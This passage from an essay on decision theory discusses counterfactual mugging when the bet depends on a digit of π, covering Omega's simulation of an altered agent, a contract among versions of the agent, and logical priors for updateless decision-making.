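In the comments on his own post, Schmied suggests a repair that doesn't need impossible worlds, which is to treat the discovery of a logical fact as an experience like any other, one that can mislead. Nadia thinks that the digit is even. Perhaps it is odd, and she is a mistaken version of herself inside Omega's prediction. If so, her payment earns the real Nadia $10,000. People do get digits wrong. Schmied's own example gives the twentieth digit of π as 8, which has the right parity, but the digit is 6, or 4 if one counts the 3 before the decimal point.

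As in the coin game, she should pay if her probability of being in this position is above about 0.01. Ordinary doubts about arithmetic won't raise that probability so high. If her program goes wrong once in a million runs, and she counts every such error in favour of paying, the expected value of paying is still about −$99.99.

But the probability might be close to a half. Suppose that whenever the digit is odd, Omega makes its prediction by altering a copy of Nadia so that her calculation comes out even. Then she would find "even" whatever the digit was, and the result would give her no evidence about the digit. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* argues along these lines that the agent cannot tell whether its code returned an answer because the answer is true or because Omega changed the code, so it should act as if it didn't know. It can do so while believing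 that mathematical truths could never have been otherwise. Even someone who holds the actual-world view could pay on these grounds.

Nesov's post describes how Omega might alter the copy. A step in Nadia's decision procedure calculates the digit and returns "odd" or "even". Omega replaces that step's output with "even", runs the rest, and sees whether she pays. This is easy in a short program with one such step.

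Martín Soto's 2023 draft report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, quoted in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, objects that nobody knows how to do this in general. With a coin, Omega can feed Nadia's procedure a different observation and watch what it does, without inconsistency. With a digit, Omega can tell a copy of Nadia that the digit is even, but the copy may calculate it herself, find that it is odd, and conclude that she is in a simulation. Omega would therefore have to falsify part of her thinking as well, and there is no principled way to identify which part of a computation finds the parity.

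The best policy depends on how far Omega goes. Compare an Omega that merely tells the copy "even" with one that also makes her calculation agree:

| Policy on being told "even" | Average value if Omega only tells the copy | Average value if Omega also alters her calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without checking | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Check, and pay only if the digit is really odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

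Against the first Omega, Nadia does best by trusting her own arithmetic. If the digit is even, she works this out and keeps her $100. If it is odd, the copy catches the lie and pays, and the real Nadia gets the prize. Against the second Omega, the same policy earns nothing, because the copy finds "even" and refuses. Under the rules, Omega rewards her if she *would have paid had the digit been even*, which could refer to what either copy does.

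Schmied was unconvinced. He replied that some part of the computation obviously does find the parity, so the idea makes sense in principle and the difficulty of carrying it out is technical. He later withdrew some of his wording. He may be right about a procedure in which a single step finds the parity. But a person may remember the digit from a table, check it by a second method, or notice that the digits around it no longer fit. Omega has to decide how many of these processes to change, and different decisions may produce copies that choose differently.

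This problem is worse with simpler facts. One commenter asked Nesov whether he would still pay if the game depended on whether 0 is even, and how anyone could work out what he would do if it were odd. Nesov thought this case differs only in degree, because the fact is connected to more of what a person knows and so is harder to alter. Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Multiplying one digit at a time gives 38, while adding three thirteens gives 39, so the question has no answer until we specify the method.

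### A contract with someone who cannot exist

A commenter on *Disentangling four motivations* offers the other repair, which treats agents with different mathematical beliefs as parties to a contract. In Nadia's case there are three: Nadia herself, who knows that the digit is even, a Nadia who has not calculated it, and a Nadia who has found that it is odd. No sane version of the third can exist, so the first has no direct reason to deal with her. But the second doesn't know this and has to take the third seriously, and the first has reason to take the second seriously. The Nadia who knows the digit therefore gives weight to the impossible one indirectly. The commenter also prefers many small agreements of this kind to one grand policy "of mysterious origin".

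This explains how an impossible party could affect a choice without anyone believing in her. It is less clear that caring about one party in the chain means caring about the next. Someone may care about a friend who believes in ghosts without caring about the ghosts. If the friend once asked him to leave food out for them, he might do it, but for the friend's sake. Similarly, Nadia would be paying for the sake of her earlier, ignorant self, which makes the contract look much like a commitment. If she never had such an earlier self, or never agreed to anything, she again has only an imaginary predecessor and needs a reason to obey it.

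People honour agreements about mathematics after learning the answer. If Nadia bets a friend $100 that the digit is odd and it turns out to be 8, she owes him the money, and it would be absurd to refuse to pay because he could not possibly have lost. But her friend exists and is waiting to be paid, unlike the Nadia who finds an odd digit.

It is also not obvious that the parties should bargain from ignorance. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* considers people who must combine their goals in an AI they are building together. They can fix the weight of each person's goals now, knowing that the weights will probably look wrong once the mathematics is clear, or let the AI set them later when it knows more. The post asks whether they should even bargain as if they knew less than they do. The contract repair is incomplete without an answer, because its terms depend on which facts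 the parties agree to forget.

### What a theory would have to define

A theory on which Nadia should pay would need starting weights for mathematical claims. Ordinary probability gives every theorem a weight of 1, so the claim that the digit is odd gets 0. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* tries giving each complete theory a "quality", the chance that it passes a randomly chosen test of consistency. A consistent theory scores 1, and one with a single false digit might score only slightly less. A statement's quality is that of the highest-quality theory containing it.

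The attempt can fail when Omega has to predict what Nadia would do if the digit were different. Suppose there are a million equally likely tests. A theory in which the digit is odd and Nadia pays might fail three of them and score 0.999997, and a theory in which the digit is odd and she refuses might fail three others and score the same. Omega then cannot use the scores to predict whether she would pay.

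So the theory would also have to define what follows from a false mathematical supposition. One proposal, from the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, is to compare proofs. If the digit is even, both "if it is odd, she pays" and "if it is odd, she refuses" are provable, since anything follows from a falsehood. But if Nadia's procedure is simply to pay, the first has a short proof that doesn't involve π, while the second needs a longer proof, which first shows that the digit isn't odd. Omega should believe the statement with the shorter proof. This fails when the digit is easy to work out, because then both proofs are short. The proposal's defender replied that Nadia would then have known the answer in advance and would never have wanted to commit herself, so perhaps she shouldn't pay. That would at least explain why 2 + 2 = 4 should be treated differently from the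 10,000th digit of π.

Part of this work is necessary even if nobody cares about impossible worlds. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that decision theory needs logically impossible suppositions, because a deterministic agent that compares its options has to consider outputs that its program does not give, as Fiona did in front of the full box. Philosophers of language also use impossible worlds, and *Impossible worlds are here to stay* (2026) defends them. But an agent can reason about an impossible world without caring what happens to the people in it. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* treats these as separate tasks and raises the question of whether solving the problem of untaken acts would also give us logical updatelessness.

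Finally, the theory would have to specify how early a state of knowledge the agent should choose from. If it is too late, Nadia already knows the digit and refuses. If it is too early, she uses the weights of someone who can hardly add, and if those weights are bad, nothing she proves later can correct them. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* gives such "trapped priors" as one reason to think updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments.

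A compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations, which is roughly what Dai says the early versions of UDT do. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It pays Omega when the coin lands tails, but refuses when the bet is on a digit of π and it has calculated that the digit is even. If it expects a bet of the second kind, it can still commit to paying before it calculates the digit.
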